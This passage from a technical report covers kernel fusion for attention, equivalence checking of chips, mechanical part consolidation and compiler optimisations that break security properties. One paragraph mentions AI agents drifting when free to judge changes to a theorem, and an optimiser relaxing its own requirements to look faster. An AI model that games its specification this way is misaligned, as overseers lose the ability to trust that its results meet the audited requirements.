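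For the scores 1, 3 and 2, the running total starts at 1. The second score raises the maximum by 2, so the total becomes $1\times e^{-2}+1\approx1.135$, and the third adds $e^{-1}$ to make 1.503. Subtracting the true maximum, 3, from every score before summing gives the same total, $e^{-2}+1+e^{-1}$. A kernel can therefore load the keys and values one block at a time, update three running quantities for each query, and discard the scores.

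### Why the result is not the same bit for bit

The proof uses ordinary algebra, and floating-point numbers do not obey it because the computer rounds after every operation. In the usual 2-byte format, the numbers just above 2048 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 2048 gives 2049, which the computer rounds back to 2048, so

$$(2048+1)+1=2048\qquad\text{but}\qquad 2048+(1+1)=2050.$$

The running version groups its additions differently and also rounds each correction factor. The patient program avoids the problem because it adds integers, whose sum does not depend on order as long as nothing overflows.

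Even a fusion that keeps the order of the additions can change the bits of the result. A module that stores its scores as 2-byte numbers rounds them when it writes them to memory. If a fused kernel keeps the scores in 4-byte registers, it skips that rounding and gets a slightly different result, which is usually more accurate. Block size determines how the kernel groups its sums, so a tool that picks the fastest block size for each chip can produce different bits from the same source.

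*Flashlight* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a compiler extension that derives the running softmax automatically, warns users that the rewrite is exact for real numbers but may be imprecise in floating point. The proofs in *Neptune* (Zhao, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) also assume real numbers, so the paper measures the error of its compiler's kernels against unfused attention computed in 8-byte numbers. When the kernels processed a whole text at once, their error was no larger than that of two other fused implementations. Results that differ in their bits need not be less accurate, but a checker that requires exact equality has to reject all these kernels.

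### How far compilers find the fusion themselves

*FlashFormer* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of fusion. Compilers now routinely merge an operation that treats each number separately into a neighbouring matrix multiplication, but fusions that restructure several operations, as FlashAttention does, are harder. According to *Blockbuster, Part 1* (2025), people had to discover FlashAttention because the fusion algorithms of the time were too weak. The paper's algorithm applies substitution rules to a description of how blocks of data move between slow and fast memory. Starting from plain attention, it arrives at FlashAttention, except that it leaves the subtraction of the maximum to a separate step.

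Flashlight starts from ordinary code for PyTorch, a neural network framework, and the user only has to set a flag. PyTorch's compiler normally uses prewritten routines for matrix multiplications, and it can fuse few other operations with them. Flashlight instead treats a matrix multiplication as an ordinary loop that adds up products. It can then run some parallel loops in sequence, so that the kernel uses each result immediately instead of storing it. It merges the two passes of the softmax using the rule $e^{a+b}=e^ae^b$.

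Neptune's method is more general. It first merges the loops as if the second did not depend on the first, which gives a wrong program, and then looks for a formula that repairs the result. Suppose each term of the second loop is $g(r,c)$, where $r$ comes from the first loop and $c$ is an input. The repair has to turn a term computed with an old value $r$ into the term for a new value $r'$. Neptune solves for $c$ and recomputes the term. For softmax, $g(r,c)=e^{c-r}$, so a term $t$ came from $c=r+\ln t$, and the repaired term is

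$$e^{(r+\ln t)-r'}=t\,e^{r-r'},$$

which is the correction factor in the running softmax. A symbolic solver then checks that repairing a sum gives the same result as repairing each term in it. The same procedure finds a one-pass method for the length of a vector whose squares would otherwise overflow. Neptune still needs a recipe from the user that lists the main transformations. For attention, the plain code and the recipe take 38 and 28 lines, compared with 650 for a handwritten kernel in the GPU language Triton.

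The procedure can also miss a known fusion. Neptune's solver cannot derive Welford's algorithm, which computes a mean and a variance in one pass, because it does not account for the relation between the old mean, the new mean and the latest number. This is purely a failure of the search, since the rules would permit the faster program.

The table compares the speed of generated kernels with that of handwritten ones, where 1 means equal. It also includes the compilers *FlashFuser* (2025), which lets a chip's cores pass intermediate results directly to one another, and *TIRx* (2026), whose user writes out the fusion techniques in about 800 lines of Python.

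| System | Who supplies the fusion | Handwritten competitor | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashlight | The compiler | FlashInfer, on two Nvidia chips | Below 1 in almost all cases, except for one variant of attention |
| Neptune | The compiler, following a recipe | The best library in each of 256 cases | 1.07 on average, at least 1 in 101 cases |
| Neptune, plain attention over a whole text | The compiler, following a recipe | The best library on Nvidia's A100 | 0.84 |
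| FlashFuser | The compiler | Tuned libraries on Nvidia's H100 | Up to 3.3 |
| TIRx | The programmer | FlashAttention-4 on Nvidia's B200 | 1.00, or 0.96 if tokens may use only earlier tokens |

Neptune's results varied widely around their average. For the three most popular forms of attention over a whole text, it reached only 0.80 to 0.84 of the best library's speed on the A100. On an AMD chip, when the model was producing one token at a time, it was more than five times faster than the best library for two operators. Zhao and colleagues attribute the libraries' strength on popular operators and chips to manual optimisation, so compilers seem to be most useful for the operators and chips that experts have spent the least time optimising.

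Flashlight's deficit comes from computing scores that it then discards. Many models allow a token to use only earlier tokens, so about half of the scores have no effect. FlashInfer skips blocks of such scores. Nothing in the source prevents Flashlight from doing the same, but You et al. leave this to future work.

The choice of competitor also affects these comparisons. In *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a Triton kernel was 1.31 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 on the B200, but FlashAttention-2 dates from 2023, before that chip. *TIRx* matched the newer FlashAttention-4 on the B200, and in its tests kernels in Triton and its relative Gluon were slower by an average factor of 1.23. Handwritten code becomes outdated when the hardware changes, until experts rewrite it and overtake the compilers again.

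Compilers can go out of date in the same way. The CUDA Tile evaluation also ran one attention kernel on two chips of the same generation. The kernel was written in Nvidia's CuTile language, with the fusion already in the source. It was 2.51 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 on the B200 but 47% slower on the RTX PRO 6000. The evaluation attributes this difference mainly to the compiler, which Nvidia seems to have optimised for its data-centre chips first.

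AI agents can take over some of the experts' work. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an agent that wrote attention kernels for two generations of Nvidia chips without using any of the usual libraries. On both generations, its kernels were on average faster than the ones they were meant to replace, although they ran at 0.94 of the original speed for heads of width 256. Several of the decisive gains came from outside the main computation, where an optimiser that works on one kernel at a time would not find them. One such gain came from removing a copy that took about 38 microseconds per call.

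All of these compilers appeared after FlashAttention was published, and their designers knew what they were looking for. Rediscovering it is weaker evidence than finding something new. *Blockbuster, Part 1* claims two new kernels, each of which merges a normalisation step with the matrix operations after it. If such results become common, the search shortfall may be the easier of the two to reduce.

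A whole product also gains less speed than its kernels do, as with the rewritten functions in Ye and colleagues' applications. FlashFuser's kernels were up to 3.3 times as fast as tuned libraries, but they sped up complete workloads by a factor of only 1.24. Flashlight made one kind of attention in AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, at least five times as fast, but AlphaFold as a whole ran only 6–9% faster.

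### Gains that need a different requirement

Some of the largest improvements are unavailable to any optimiser that preserves the source. *High Performance Protocol Architecture* (Dabbous and Diot, 1996), an early comparison from network software, tested two proposals for making layered protocols faster.

Merging the loops in which successive layers process the same data gained 40–50% in simple experiments with two or three operations, but only about 10% in a working three-layer protocol. Memory accesses fell by 26%, but the cache miss rate was no lower than in a careful unfused version.

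The other proposal changed what the network had to deliver. The standard protocol, TCP, delivers data strictly in order, so one lost packet holds up everything behind it. A program that displays a picture does not need this, because it can paint each part as soon as it arrives. Dabbous and Diot built a picture viewer that accepted parts in any order, and report that it was more than 200% more efficient than the TCP version over the Internet. On a local network, which loses almost nothing, the TCP version was slightly faster. The two versions also differed in how they requested lost data and in whether they ran inside the operating system, so delivery order may not explain the whole difference. A faithful optimisation of TCP must still deliver data in order, so it could not recover any gain that came from dropping that requirement.

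Automatic generation did well once they had relaxed that requirement. Dabbous and Diot wrote a formal specification of the viewer and had a compiler generate the program. The generated program transferred 62.1 kilobits per second between France and Australia, compared with 51.3 for the handwritten version. On a local network, the two versions were equally fast. Changing Internet traffic might partly explain the long-distance result, but the generated code was clearly competitive.

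Attention offers similar choices. In *sliding-window* attention, each token uses only the most recent tokens, say 256 of them. With 4,096 tokens, the model then needs about a sixteenth of the scores in the full matrix. *Performer* replaces the softmax with an approximation that takes less computation. Both methods change the model's results by more than any tolerance for rounding would allow, so somebody has to test whether the new results are good enough for the model's purpose.

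Changing a data format can have the same effect. Ensemble's compressed headers shortened messages, but only among machines that all used the new format.

### Three levels of permission

Auditors can decide in advance how much freedom to give the optimiser. That choice affects both the possible gain and how much of the audit people have to repeat.

| Permission | What the optimiser may do | Example of a gain | What people must audit again |
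|---|---|---|---|
| Same bits | Anything that leaves every output unchanged | The patient program's memory traffic falls by half | Nothing, provided the source states everything they care about |
| Same specification | Choose any result that the specification allows | Attention no longer stores 33.6 MB of scores | The specification, including every outcome it newly allows |
| Renegotiated requirements | Propose a different result, format or division of work | Sliding-window attention computes a sixteenth of the scores | The new source, and whatever relied on the old requirement |

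Requiring bit-identical output can still allow large speedups when a program works with integers or text. Under this requirement, Ye and colleagues' agent made a function more than 4,000 times faster by replacing an exponential search with a table. The requirement suits numerical code poorly because it preserves unwanted rounding errors and rules out the running softmax.

At the level of the same specification, the auditors do most of the additional work before fusion, deciding what to allow. A small tolerance in one module can have a large effect elsewhere. For example, if a language model gives two candidate words almost the same probability, a rounding difference in attention can change which one it picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. Bounding the error of each kernel does not bound this effect, so the auditors need to decide whether the product's users can accept it.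 A paper by You and colleagues, citing the original work on FlashAttention, reports no observable loss in model accuracy from such rewrites. That is evidence about average quality, which may not satisfy someone who needs the same answer every time.

Renegotiation can produce a program that the old audit does not cover. For example, a program that no longer keeps packets in order, or that ignores distant tokens, does not refine the old source $S$. The team has to write a new source $S'$, audit it, and check what depended on the old behaviour. Modular source can limit this work, because if only the picture viewer relied on the order of delivery, the auditors may not need to re-audit most of the other modules.

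An AI could help by identifying the requirement that blocks a faster design, as Parnas did with the order of his rotations. People should still decide whether to relax that requirement. Paradigm's agents tended to drift when they were free to judge changes to a theorem themselves, and an optimiser that can relax its own requirements can always make a program faster by doing so.

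## Fusion in chips and mechanical products

Chip designers have for decades audited one version of a design and shipped another. They write and review a *hardware description*, which resembles a program divided into modules, and a tool turns it into a network of logic gates. An *equivalence checker* then tries to prove that the gates do what the description requires, as translation validation does for software. Mechanical engineers also merge parts, which sometimes makes a product much lighter, but they have no comparable way to check the result.

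### From modules to gates

A digital chip consists mainly of gates and registers. A *gate* computes a simple function of bits. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. A *register* stores a bit and replaces it with a new one at each tick of a clock. Between ticks, the stored bits and the chip's inputs pass through the gates, which produce the chip's outputs and the next values for the registers.

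*Synthesis* translates the hardware description into gates. The synthesis tool can keep the modules separate or *flatten* the design, removing the module boundaries so that it can simplify gates across them. Flattening is the hardware counterpart of inlining.

Suppose a circuit that monitors the patient's sensor has two modules with one gate each. Let $a$ be 1 when the sensor is loose and $b$ be 1 when the reading is out of range. The first module computes $u=a\wedge b$ (AND), and the second raises an alarm $y=u\vee a$ (OR). Neither module can be simplified alone. After flattening, the tool can prove that $y$ always equals $a$, because $u$ is 1 only when $a$ is. It deletes both gates and connects $a$ directly to the alarm.

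A flattened chip is still modular at a lower level. Whitney (2002) explains in *Physical Limits to Modularity* that designers assemble chips from a library of small components that specialists have already validated. Until about 1980, designers could also shape individual components to fit the available space, a form of integral co-design. Giving that up wastes some space, but Whitney argues that keeping it would have made it impossible to design complex chips quickly.

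### How an equivalence checker works

The checker first pairs each register in the source with one in the fused circuit, often by name. It then treats each pair's stored bit as an input to the gates that read it, and the bit's next value as an output of the gates that compute it. This divides the chip into pieces without memory. The alarm circuit has no registers, so it is already one such piece.

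Next, the checker joins the two versions into a single circuit, which engineers call a *miter*. Both versions receive the same $a$ and $b$, and their outputs go to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ:

$$d=\bigl((a\wedge b)\vee a\bigr)\oplus a.$$

If the circuits had several outputs, the checker would add an XOR gate for each pair of corresponding outputs and combine the results with OR, so that any difference would set $d$ to 1.

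Finally, the checker has a *SAT solver*, a simpler relative of the SMT solver in Alive2, search for input bits that make $d=1$. The solver can proceed by cases:

- If $a=1$, the OR gate makes $y=1$. Both versions output 1, so $d=0$.
- If $a=0$, the AND gate makes $u=0$, and the OR gate then makes $y=0$. Both versions output 0, so again $d=0$.

No input raises $d$, which proves that the two versions agree. If the tool had mistakenly connected $b$ to the alarm, the solver could have returned $a=1$, $b=0$ as a counterexample, in which the sensor is loose but the fused circuit raises no alarm.

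The solver settled all four inputs without choosing a value for $b$. Such shortcuts are essential in larger circuits because a piece with 64 input bits has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible inputs, too many to try individually.

Checking the pieces is enough for the whole chip. Let $s$ be the contents of the registers and $x$ the chip's inputs, and let $n$ and $o$ be the functions that give the next register contents and the outputs. The checker establishes that

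$$n_S(s,x)=n_F(s,x)\quad\text{and}\quad o_S(s,x)=o_F(s,x)\quad\text{for every }s\text{ and }x.$$

If the matched registers also start with equal values, they are equal after the first tick, therefore after the second, and so on. The result holds for runs of any length, whereas Alive2's results hold only up to a loop bound. The method also works after flattening, because a tool can remove the module boundaries and still keep the registers as points of comparison. Alive2 has no such points when LLVM's optimiser inlines a function.

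This method can raise false alarms because it compares the circuits for every possible $s$, including register contents that never occur. If two registers are never both 1, the synthesis tool may use that fact to remove a gate. The checker will then report a difference for the impossible case unless someone supplies the fact and proves it. Designers can also mark an output as unimportant in certain situations. The checker must then accept any value the fused circuit produces for that output in those situations, so the relation is refinement, not equality.

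### Moved registers and merged arithmetic

Some optimisations do move the registers, which engineers call *retiming*. The slowest path between registers limits the clock speed. If the gates before a register take 6 nanoseconds and those after it take 2, each clock cycle must last at least 6 nanoseconds. Moving the register ahead of a 2-nanosecond gate on the slower path makes both paths 4 nanoseconds long, so the chip can run 1.5 times as fast.

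Simple register matching can fail after retiming. Suppose the source stores two bits in registers $p$ and $q$ and then computes $p\wedge q$. The retimed circuit computes the AND first and stores only the result, in a register $r$. No single register in the source corresponds to $r$, so the checker needs the relation $r=p\wedge q$, which the synthesis tool can supply as a hint. The relation must also hold at the start, because if $p$ and $q$ start at 1 but $r$ starts at 0, the first output is wrong. Without a hint, the checker may have to work out which combinations of register values can occur, and $k$ registers have up to $2^k$ combinations.

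Merged arithmetic is hard to check for a different reason. If two modules compute $ab$ and $ac$ and a third adds the results, a flattening tool could compute $a(b+c)$ instead, which saves a multiplier, one of the larger circuits on a chip. The two formulas are equal by the distributive law, but a SAT solver works with individual bits, and few signals inside one version match a signal inside the other. Checkers therefore need special methods for arithmetic, or a record of what the tool merged.

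The algebra also depends on how many bits the circuit keeps. If $b$ and $c$ are both 128 and the fused circuit keeps only 8 bits of their sum, the sum wraps from 256 to 0, and the circuit outputs 0 instead of $256a$.

AI can also propose such changes. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly edits code with language models and keeps the better versions, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the hardware description of one of Google's AI chips. Google's chip designers confirmed that the new version was correct. The gain is modest evidence of AI's value here, because ordinary synthesis tools found the same saving later in the design process.

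### What the equivalence proof leaves out

An equivalence proof covers only the bits at each clock tick. It assumes that every signal settles before the next tick, which engineers must establish with a separate timing analysis. They also estimate power and heat separately. Whitney notes that placing too many heat-producing components close together can cause failures that examining each component alone would not reveal. Another tool compares the finished layout with the network of gates. None of these checks protects against a manufacturing defect or a stray particle that flips a bit, and a malicious tool could still alter the design afterwards.

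The proof is nevertheless a good guide to the physical chip, because chips are built to suppress small disturbances. In Whitney's example of a 5-volt chip, a gate reads anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as 0 and anything from 4.5 to 5 volts as 1, so a small voltage error within those ranges doesn't change the value. Gates also draw almost no power from one another, so a component behaves essentially the same whatever it is connected to. Formal semantics works for chips partly because engineers use space and power to make the hardware match it.

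### One part for several jobs

In Ulrich's integral trailer, the bodywork is also the suspension. *Sharing in Design* (Chakrabarti, 2001) gives a simpler example, a lamp that hangs from its own electrical cable. Ulrich popularised the term *function sharing* for one part performing two functions.

Ulrich's doctoral thesis, *Computation and pre-parametric design* (1988), supervised by Warren Seering, included a program that automates structure sharing, in which one part serves several functions. Chakrabarti and Regno describe the program in *A New Approach to Structure Sharing* (2001). The program starts from the functions a product needs and lays out a design with a separate physical part for each element of the working principle. It then deletes each part in turn, tests whether the remaining parts have other properties that can do the missing job, and puts the part back if they don't.

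An ammeter, which measures electric current, illustrates such a step. In the conventional design, current in a coil produces a twisting force, a bar transmits it, and a separate spring resists it. If the spring is removed, the bar may be able to replace it, because any bar resists twisting. Removing the bar leaves nothing to transmit the force, so the bar has to be put back. Chakrabarti and Regno's program proposed an ammeter in which a single bar does both jobs.

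A bar that was thick enough merely to transmit the force may be too stiff to act as the spring. For a round bar of length $L$ and diameter $d$, a twisting force $T$ produces an angle $\theta$ and a maximum stress $\tau$ of

$$\theta=\frac{32\,T L}{\pi G d^4},\qquad \tau=\frac{16\,T}{\pi d^3},$$

where $G$ is the stiffness of the material. Halving the diameter makes the bar twist 16 times as far, but it also multiplies the stress by 8. The bar now flexes with every reading, so it could eventually crack from fatigue. A program that compares only lists of functions would miss this.

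Chakrabarti and Regno object that Ulrich's program is slow and can miss cases in which two acts of sharing depend on each other. Their alternative starts from physical effects. In a piezoelectric force sensor, for instance, three effects turn force into stress, stress into charge, and charge into voltage. The program first assigns a crystal to each effect, then detects the repeated component and replaces the three crystals with one. It reproduced the known design for all 15 families of sensors and found other designs for seven of them. But its designs were qualitative concepts, without the dimensions needed to establish that a sensor would work well.

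Hall (1991), in *Program Improvement by Automatic Redistribution of Intermediate Results*, extended function sharing from machines to software built from general components. For example, if the patient program's first module already counts the readings, the averaging module can use that count instead of counting them again. Hall allowed only changes that reroute data or remove unused code, because these are easier to prove safe. No similar restriction would make the thinner ammeter bar safe, because its fatigue life depends on the metal.

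### Twenty parts printed as one

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, lets engineers merge parts that they previously had to make separately and join. In the best-known case, General Electric printed the fuel nozzle tip of the LEAP jet engine as one piece, replacing an assembly of about 20 parts, and put the weight saving at about 25%. Such part consolidation need not involve function sharing, because the single piece can still have a separate region for each old part.

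Inspection and repair become harder. An inspector could examine the old parts before assembly, but the passages inside a printed nozzle are enclosed from the start, so checking them takes X-ray scanning or a similar method. If one region wears out, a mechanic has to replace the whole piece. Chakrabarti and Regno warn that structure sharing in general can make a product harder to adjust, take apart, repair, reuse and recycle. They add that aerospace designers often accept this because saving material matters so much.

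### What a proof about a bracket could mean

Suppose an optimiser merges two bolted plates into one lighter bracket. Engineers can simulate how far each version bends, and a proof might show that the new one bends by at most 1 millimetre under every load up to 2,000 newtons, fits the available space, and has holes that line up with the old ones. These guarantees are useful, but they apply to a mathematical model of the bracket and cover only the properties that somebody chose to include.

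The bolted joint may have had effects that nobody listed. Its surfaces rub together slightly and absorb vibration, so the one-piece bracket may vibrate more, even though the proof about bending is still valid. For programs, a checker can compare two complete sets of behaviours, $B(S,x)$ and $B(F,x)$, but no corresponding set exists for the bolted plates. Engineers can extend the list of properties after each failure, but they cannot show that it is complete.

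A mechanical "compiler" has the same limit. *Quantitative Inference in a Mechanical Design "Compiler"* (Ward and Seering, 1989) describes a program that takes a schematic of a mechanical or hydraulic power system, specifications, and a measure of what the user values, and selects parts from catalogues. A proof about such a program could show that every selected motor has a sufficient torque rating, but it would still depend on the manufacturer's ratings and on the operating conditions in the formal description.

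Whitney holds that these limits come from physics and that better software will not remove them. Mechanical products carry substantial power, and their side effects can be as powerful as their main function. A jet engine's rotor has to be balanced to within about 0.01%, or it will destroy itself. Parts also load one another, so a transmission behaves differently when it drives a car than when it runs alone on a bench. Details too small to model or even detect can determine when a part fails from fatigue or corrosion. Whitney concludes in lecture notes (2006) that engineers have to test parts separately and then together.

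He was arguing against research sponsors who wanted mechanical engineers to copy chip design, and he offers physical reasoning and examples rather than a controlled comparison. Simulation has also improved since 2002. Better simulation covers more properties, but it doesn't supply the missing definition of all of them, so that part of his argument still stands.

Engineers could not easily make mechanical products as predictable as chips by giving each part one job. A car's automatic transmission case, for example, carries loads, holds fluid, reduces noise and keeps the gears in position. Whitney expects a design with a separate part for each function to be too big, heavy or wasteful of energy. Having one part do several jobs makes the product efficient, but it also makes the parts hard to judge one at a time.

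An audit of the one-part-per-function layout therefore applies to the fused product only for the properties in the model. People have to check every other property by inspecting and testing the product itself. Whitney points out that replacing a single part of an integral system can require building and testing another complete system, because the new part may interact with the old ones in ways nobody predicted.

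## Secrets and timing: what correct optimisation can leak

Programs have a milder version of the bracket's problem. A checker can compare everything a language's semantics defines as behaviour, but an attacker may also be able to read leftover memory or measure running time. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) gives examples of standard optimisations that researchers have proved correct but that still remove protections from the source. This can happen even if the source is well defined and the compiler has no bugs. Everything below assumes both.

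### Program state and machine state

Proofs about C compilers describe an idealised machine whose state consists of the program's variables, call stack and other memory, with no clock or cache. When a function returns, its local variables cease to exist on that machine, but on a real processor their bytes stay in memory until something overwrites them.

D'Silva and colleagues describe a correctness proof as a game between a security analyst and a compiler writer. The analyst picks a run of the optimised program, and the writer has to find a run of the source that looks the same from outside. If the analyst can see only the arguments and results of function calls, the writer can always find a match when the optimiser has removed an unused assignment. If the analyst can also read the memory that a finished function leaves behind, the writer loses, because the source would have left different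 bytes there. Since the rules are the same in both cases, D'Silva and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from the model of the machine, not from the method of proof.

### Wipes and leftover secrets

*Dead-store elimination*, which removes assignments whose values the program never reads, can delete the patient program's wipe. Similarly, Linux kernel developers had to stop GCC from deleting the code that cleared a hash in the kernel's random-number generator.

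Merging modules makes the compiler more likely to delete the wipe. If the wipe is in its own file, an ordinary compiler has to keep the call because it can't access the function's body, which might print or save the readings. Link-time optimisation gives the optimiser that body, so it can inline the code, determine that it only writes to memory the program never reads again, and delete it. A team that looks for leftover readings in the unfused debugging build would find none.

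Inlining can also keep a secret in memory longer. D'Silva and colleagues describe a function that reads a password into a local array and returns only a hash. Each call gets its own region of the stack, called a *stack frame*. After the function returns, the next call reuses that space and may overwrite the password. If the compiler inlines the function, the array becomes part of the caller's frame, and the password can stay there for as long as the caller runs. An auditor who approved the function on its own would not have considered this. An attacker still needs another flaw, such as a read beyond the end of an array, to get the password.

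A third optimisation, *code motion*, changes when the program handles a secret. Suppose a program loads a key only if it has the necessary privileges:

```c
int secret = 0;
if (priv)
    secret = KEY;
```

If most runs have those privileges, the compiler may find it faster to load the key first:

```c
int secret = KEY;
if (!priv)
    secret = 0;
```

Both versions end with the same value in `secret`, but the second briefly holds the key even in an unprivileged run. A call between the check and the load could prevent this change, but fusion removes such calls.

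### How a branch reveals a key

Some encryption methods raise a number to a secret power by going through the bits of the key. The simplest code squares a running result for every bit and does an extra multiplication only if the bit is 1. An attacker who can time each step can therefore read the key.

*Constant-time programming* prevents this by avoiding branches and memory addresses that depend on secrets. To choose between `x` and `y`, a programmer can write

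```c
mask = -bit;
r = (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

If `bit` is 1, `mask` is all ones and `r` is `x`. If `bit` is 0, `mask` is 0 and `r` is `y`. The processor executes the same instructions either way. But an optimiser may recognise the formula as a choice and replace it with a branch on the secret bit.

In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) traced one such change through LLVM 18. The encryption library BearSSL looks up a secret entry in a table by reading every entry and using a mask to keep only the secret one. A helper function compares each position with the secret position. LLVM first inlined the helper and treated the mask as a choice of whether to keep the entry. That choice stayed the same throughout the inner loop that copies an entry, so a pass called loop unswitching moved it outside the loop and turned it into a branch. The program then skipped the copying for every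 entry except the secret one. When Geimer and Maurice disabled that pass, two other passes introduced branches, and the leak disappeared only after all three were disabled.

Merging exposed the pattern here, because the optimiser could recognise it only when it had the helper's body. But separate functions are not a reliable defence. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) took code that every compiler in their study had handled safely and moved the masking step into its own function, which led a compiler to introduce a leak.

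AI optimisers can cause the same problem on a larger scale. Ye and colleagues' agent sped up a majority search by making it stop early, and the search still returns the same results as its reference. If the list were secret, however, the running time would reveal something about where the majority element occurs.

### Why secrecy compares two runs

To close the gap, the optimised program's running time must not depend on the secret, though it may be shorter than the source's. Checking this means comparing two runs of the same program with different secrets. Adding a clock to the machine and requiring the optimised program to take as long as the source would rule out any optimisation that makes the program faster.

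Let $p$ be the public input and $h$ the secret one, and let $O(P,p,h)$ be the set of things an attacker might observe when program $P$ runs on them. The program keeps $h$ secret if

$$O(P,p,h)=O(P,p,h')\quad\text{for every }p,\ h\text{ and }h'.$$

Refinement compares the artifact with the source on the same input, so it need not preserve this condition. Consider a three-line program in which the source lets the compiler choose between two values:

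```
h = secret_bit()
r = either(0, 1)
print(r)
```

An optimiser may replace the second line with `r = h`, which saves it from having to produce another value.

| Secret bit | What the source permits | What the optimised program prints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The optimised program refines the source because, for each secret, it prints an output the source permits. But the source permits the same outputs for both secrets, while the optimised program prints the secret itself.

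Real compilers leak data in a similar way. C compilers often leave unused bytes, called padding, between the fields of a data structure, and the language does not require a program to clear them. The padding may still hold whatever was in that memory before. *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes cases in which the Linux kernel passed such structures to ordinary programs and leaked kernel data in the padding.

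This makes a loose specification riskier than it looks. Parnas's relaxed interface allows the rotations in any order, so an optimiser could choose the order based on a secret and still satisfy the interface. Auditors who leave such a choice open should also require that the choice not depend on secret data.

Requiring equality instead of refinement removes the problem for everything the observations include. If $O(F,p,h)=O(S,p,h)$ for every input and the source $S$ keeps $h$ secret, then so does the artifact $F$. The equality proofs in Lean therefore prevent the artifact from adding a leak through a function's results, but not through its running time.

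### Security bugs from correct compilers

Xu and colleagues looked for security bugs that a compiler had introduced without breaking the rules of its language. They selected 4,827 reports from the GCC and LLVM bug trackers and the Linux kernel's change history, spent about 1,500 hours working on them, and found 122 such bugs.

| What the compiler did | Cause | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed security-related code | Conflicting assumption | 60 | 49% |
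| Introduced insecure instructions | Conflicting assumption | 25 | 20% |
| Reordered security-related code | Conflicting assumption | 10 | 8% |
| Let sensitive data outlive its purpose or leave its memory region | Property outside the language's rules | 21 | 17% |
| Broke a timing guarantee | Property outside the language's rules | 5 | 4% |
| Exposed data through the processor's internal behaviour | Property outside the language's rules | 1 | 1% |

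Most of the bugs arose because the compiler assumed something the programmer had not intended, often that undefined behaviour never occurs. The other 27 (22%) concern properties that the language's rules do not cover. In the last row, the compiler had turned a list of cases into a range check followed by a jump. A processor may start the jump before finishing the check, which can leave traces of secret data in its cache.

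These shares are of reported bugs and do not measure how often compilers cause each problem. Of the 21 bugs involving sensitive data, 19 came from the kernel's history and only two from the compilers' bug trackers. Xu and colleagues suspect that programmers do not report these problems because they know compiler developers will not treat them as bugs. Leaks are also easy to miss, since a program that leaves a password in memory still gives the right answer, whereas about half of the 122 bugs could crash the program.

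Xu and colleagues surveyed 62 people, including professional C programmers, researchers and graduate students. Only half knew that a correct compiler could break a security property that the language's rules don't cover.

### Measurements of constant-time code

Schneider and colleagues tested eight widely used cryptographic libraries compiled with GCC versions 5 to 13 and LLVM versions 5 to 18, at up to seven optimisation levels and for six processor architectures. They ran each cryptographic function with different secret keys in an emulator and checked whether it took different branches or used different memory addresses. Of 44,604 planned experiments, 37,818 finished.

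They successfully built 5,716 programs. Of these, 429 (7.5%) had at least one secret-dependent branch, and 368 (6.4%) had at least one secret-dependent memory access. The compiler had introduced problems in five of the eight libraries, including HACL\*, whose developers had formally verified that its source code was free of such leaks. On RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors, LLVM versions 13 to 15 replaced a mask in HACL\* with branches at every optimisation level except the lowest.

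Newer compilers tended to introduce more leaks, with a rise from LLVM 12 onwards, when LLVM began to simplify masks more aggressively. Less common processors were affected more. Even with optimisation turned off, GCC introduced a leak into the Botan library on two architectures.

The study recorded only eight runs per experiment, so it may have missed leaks. But it also did not test whether an attacker could exploit the leaks it found, which might reveal anything from a whole key to nothing useful.

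Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz (2025), in *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?*, found violations in 1,845 of 12,917 tests, which covered 93 of 127 algorithms. Many of these came from the source code, which already used secret values as table indices. Their tests of small building blocks better separate the effects of the source from those of the compiler. In 33% of the samples, C code that appeared safe produced an unsafe program, while 56% of the samples with unsafe C code produced a safe one. In GCC, an interprocedural pass accounted for all the changes from unsafe to safe, so optimising across functions can remove a leak as well as create one. CTTK, a library of constant-time routines, stayed safe under every compiler setting they tried.

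None of these experiments isolated the effect of link-time optimisation, so they do not show how much merging modules raises the risk.

### Wipes that the compiler has to keep

Microsoft's `SecureZeroMemory` and the Linux kernel's `memzero_explicit` clear memory in a way that the compiler should not be able to remove. For the patient program, calling one of them means writing 4 MB of zeros, which raises the fused version's memory traffic from 8 MB to 12 MB.

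Whether these functions work depends on what current compilers can work out. Xu and colleagues report that developers had to repair `memzero_explicit` twice, once because of an optimisation in GCC and once because of Clang. C's `volatile` keyword tells the compiler to perform every read and write of a variable, but D'Silva and colleagues note that programmers often misuse it and that compilers have implemented it incorrectly.

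Even if a wipe survives optimisation, it does not erase copies of the secret that the fused program has left in a processor register, or on the stack where it saved that register.

### Opaque annotations

*Reconciling Optimization with Secure Compilation* (Vu, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for programmers to mark values that the compiled program must produce. The operation `observe` returns its first argument unchanged, but the compiler must treat the result as unknown. The compiler may work out which variables and addresses `observe` uses, but not how the result relates to them or what data those addresses contain.

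In the patient program, the line after the wipe could be

```c
report(observe(mean, readings));
```

The reported number is still the mean. But the compiler now has to treat the number as if it might depend on the contents of the `readings` buffer, so it cannot remove the zeros. The annotation has to feed into an output like this, or the compiler could delete the annotation too.

An earlier version of the method treated each protected value as if the program had printed it. The compiler then had to keep these imaginary outputs in order, which could stop it from processing several iterations of a loop at once. Opaque annotations fix the order only where one annotation depends on another. Vu and colleagues proved that every valid optimisation preserves the values they protect, and they did not have to change LLVM's optimisation passes.

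The annotation makes ordinary correctness cover the wipe. A translation validator could treat `observe` as a call to an unknown function, and would then reject an artifact without the wipe. Somebody still has to place the annotation, and it does not cover copies that nobody has named.

### Compilers that preserve constant timing

A proof about timing needs a record of what an attacker might learn. Let $L(P,p,h)$ be the ordered list of branches that program $P$ takes and memory addresses it uses when run on public input $p$ and secret $h$. The program is constant-time if, for each $p$, this list is the same for every $h$.

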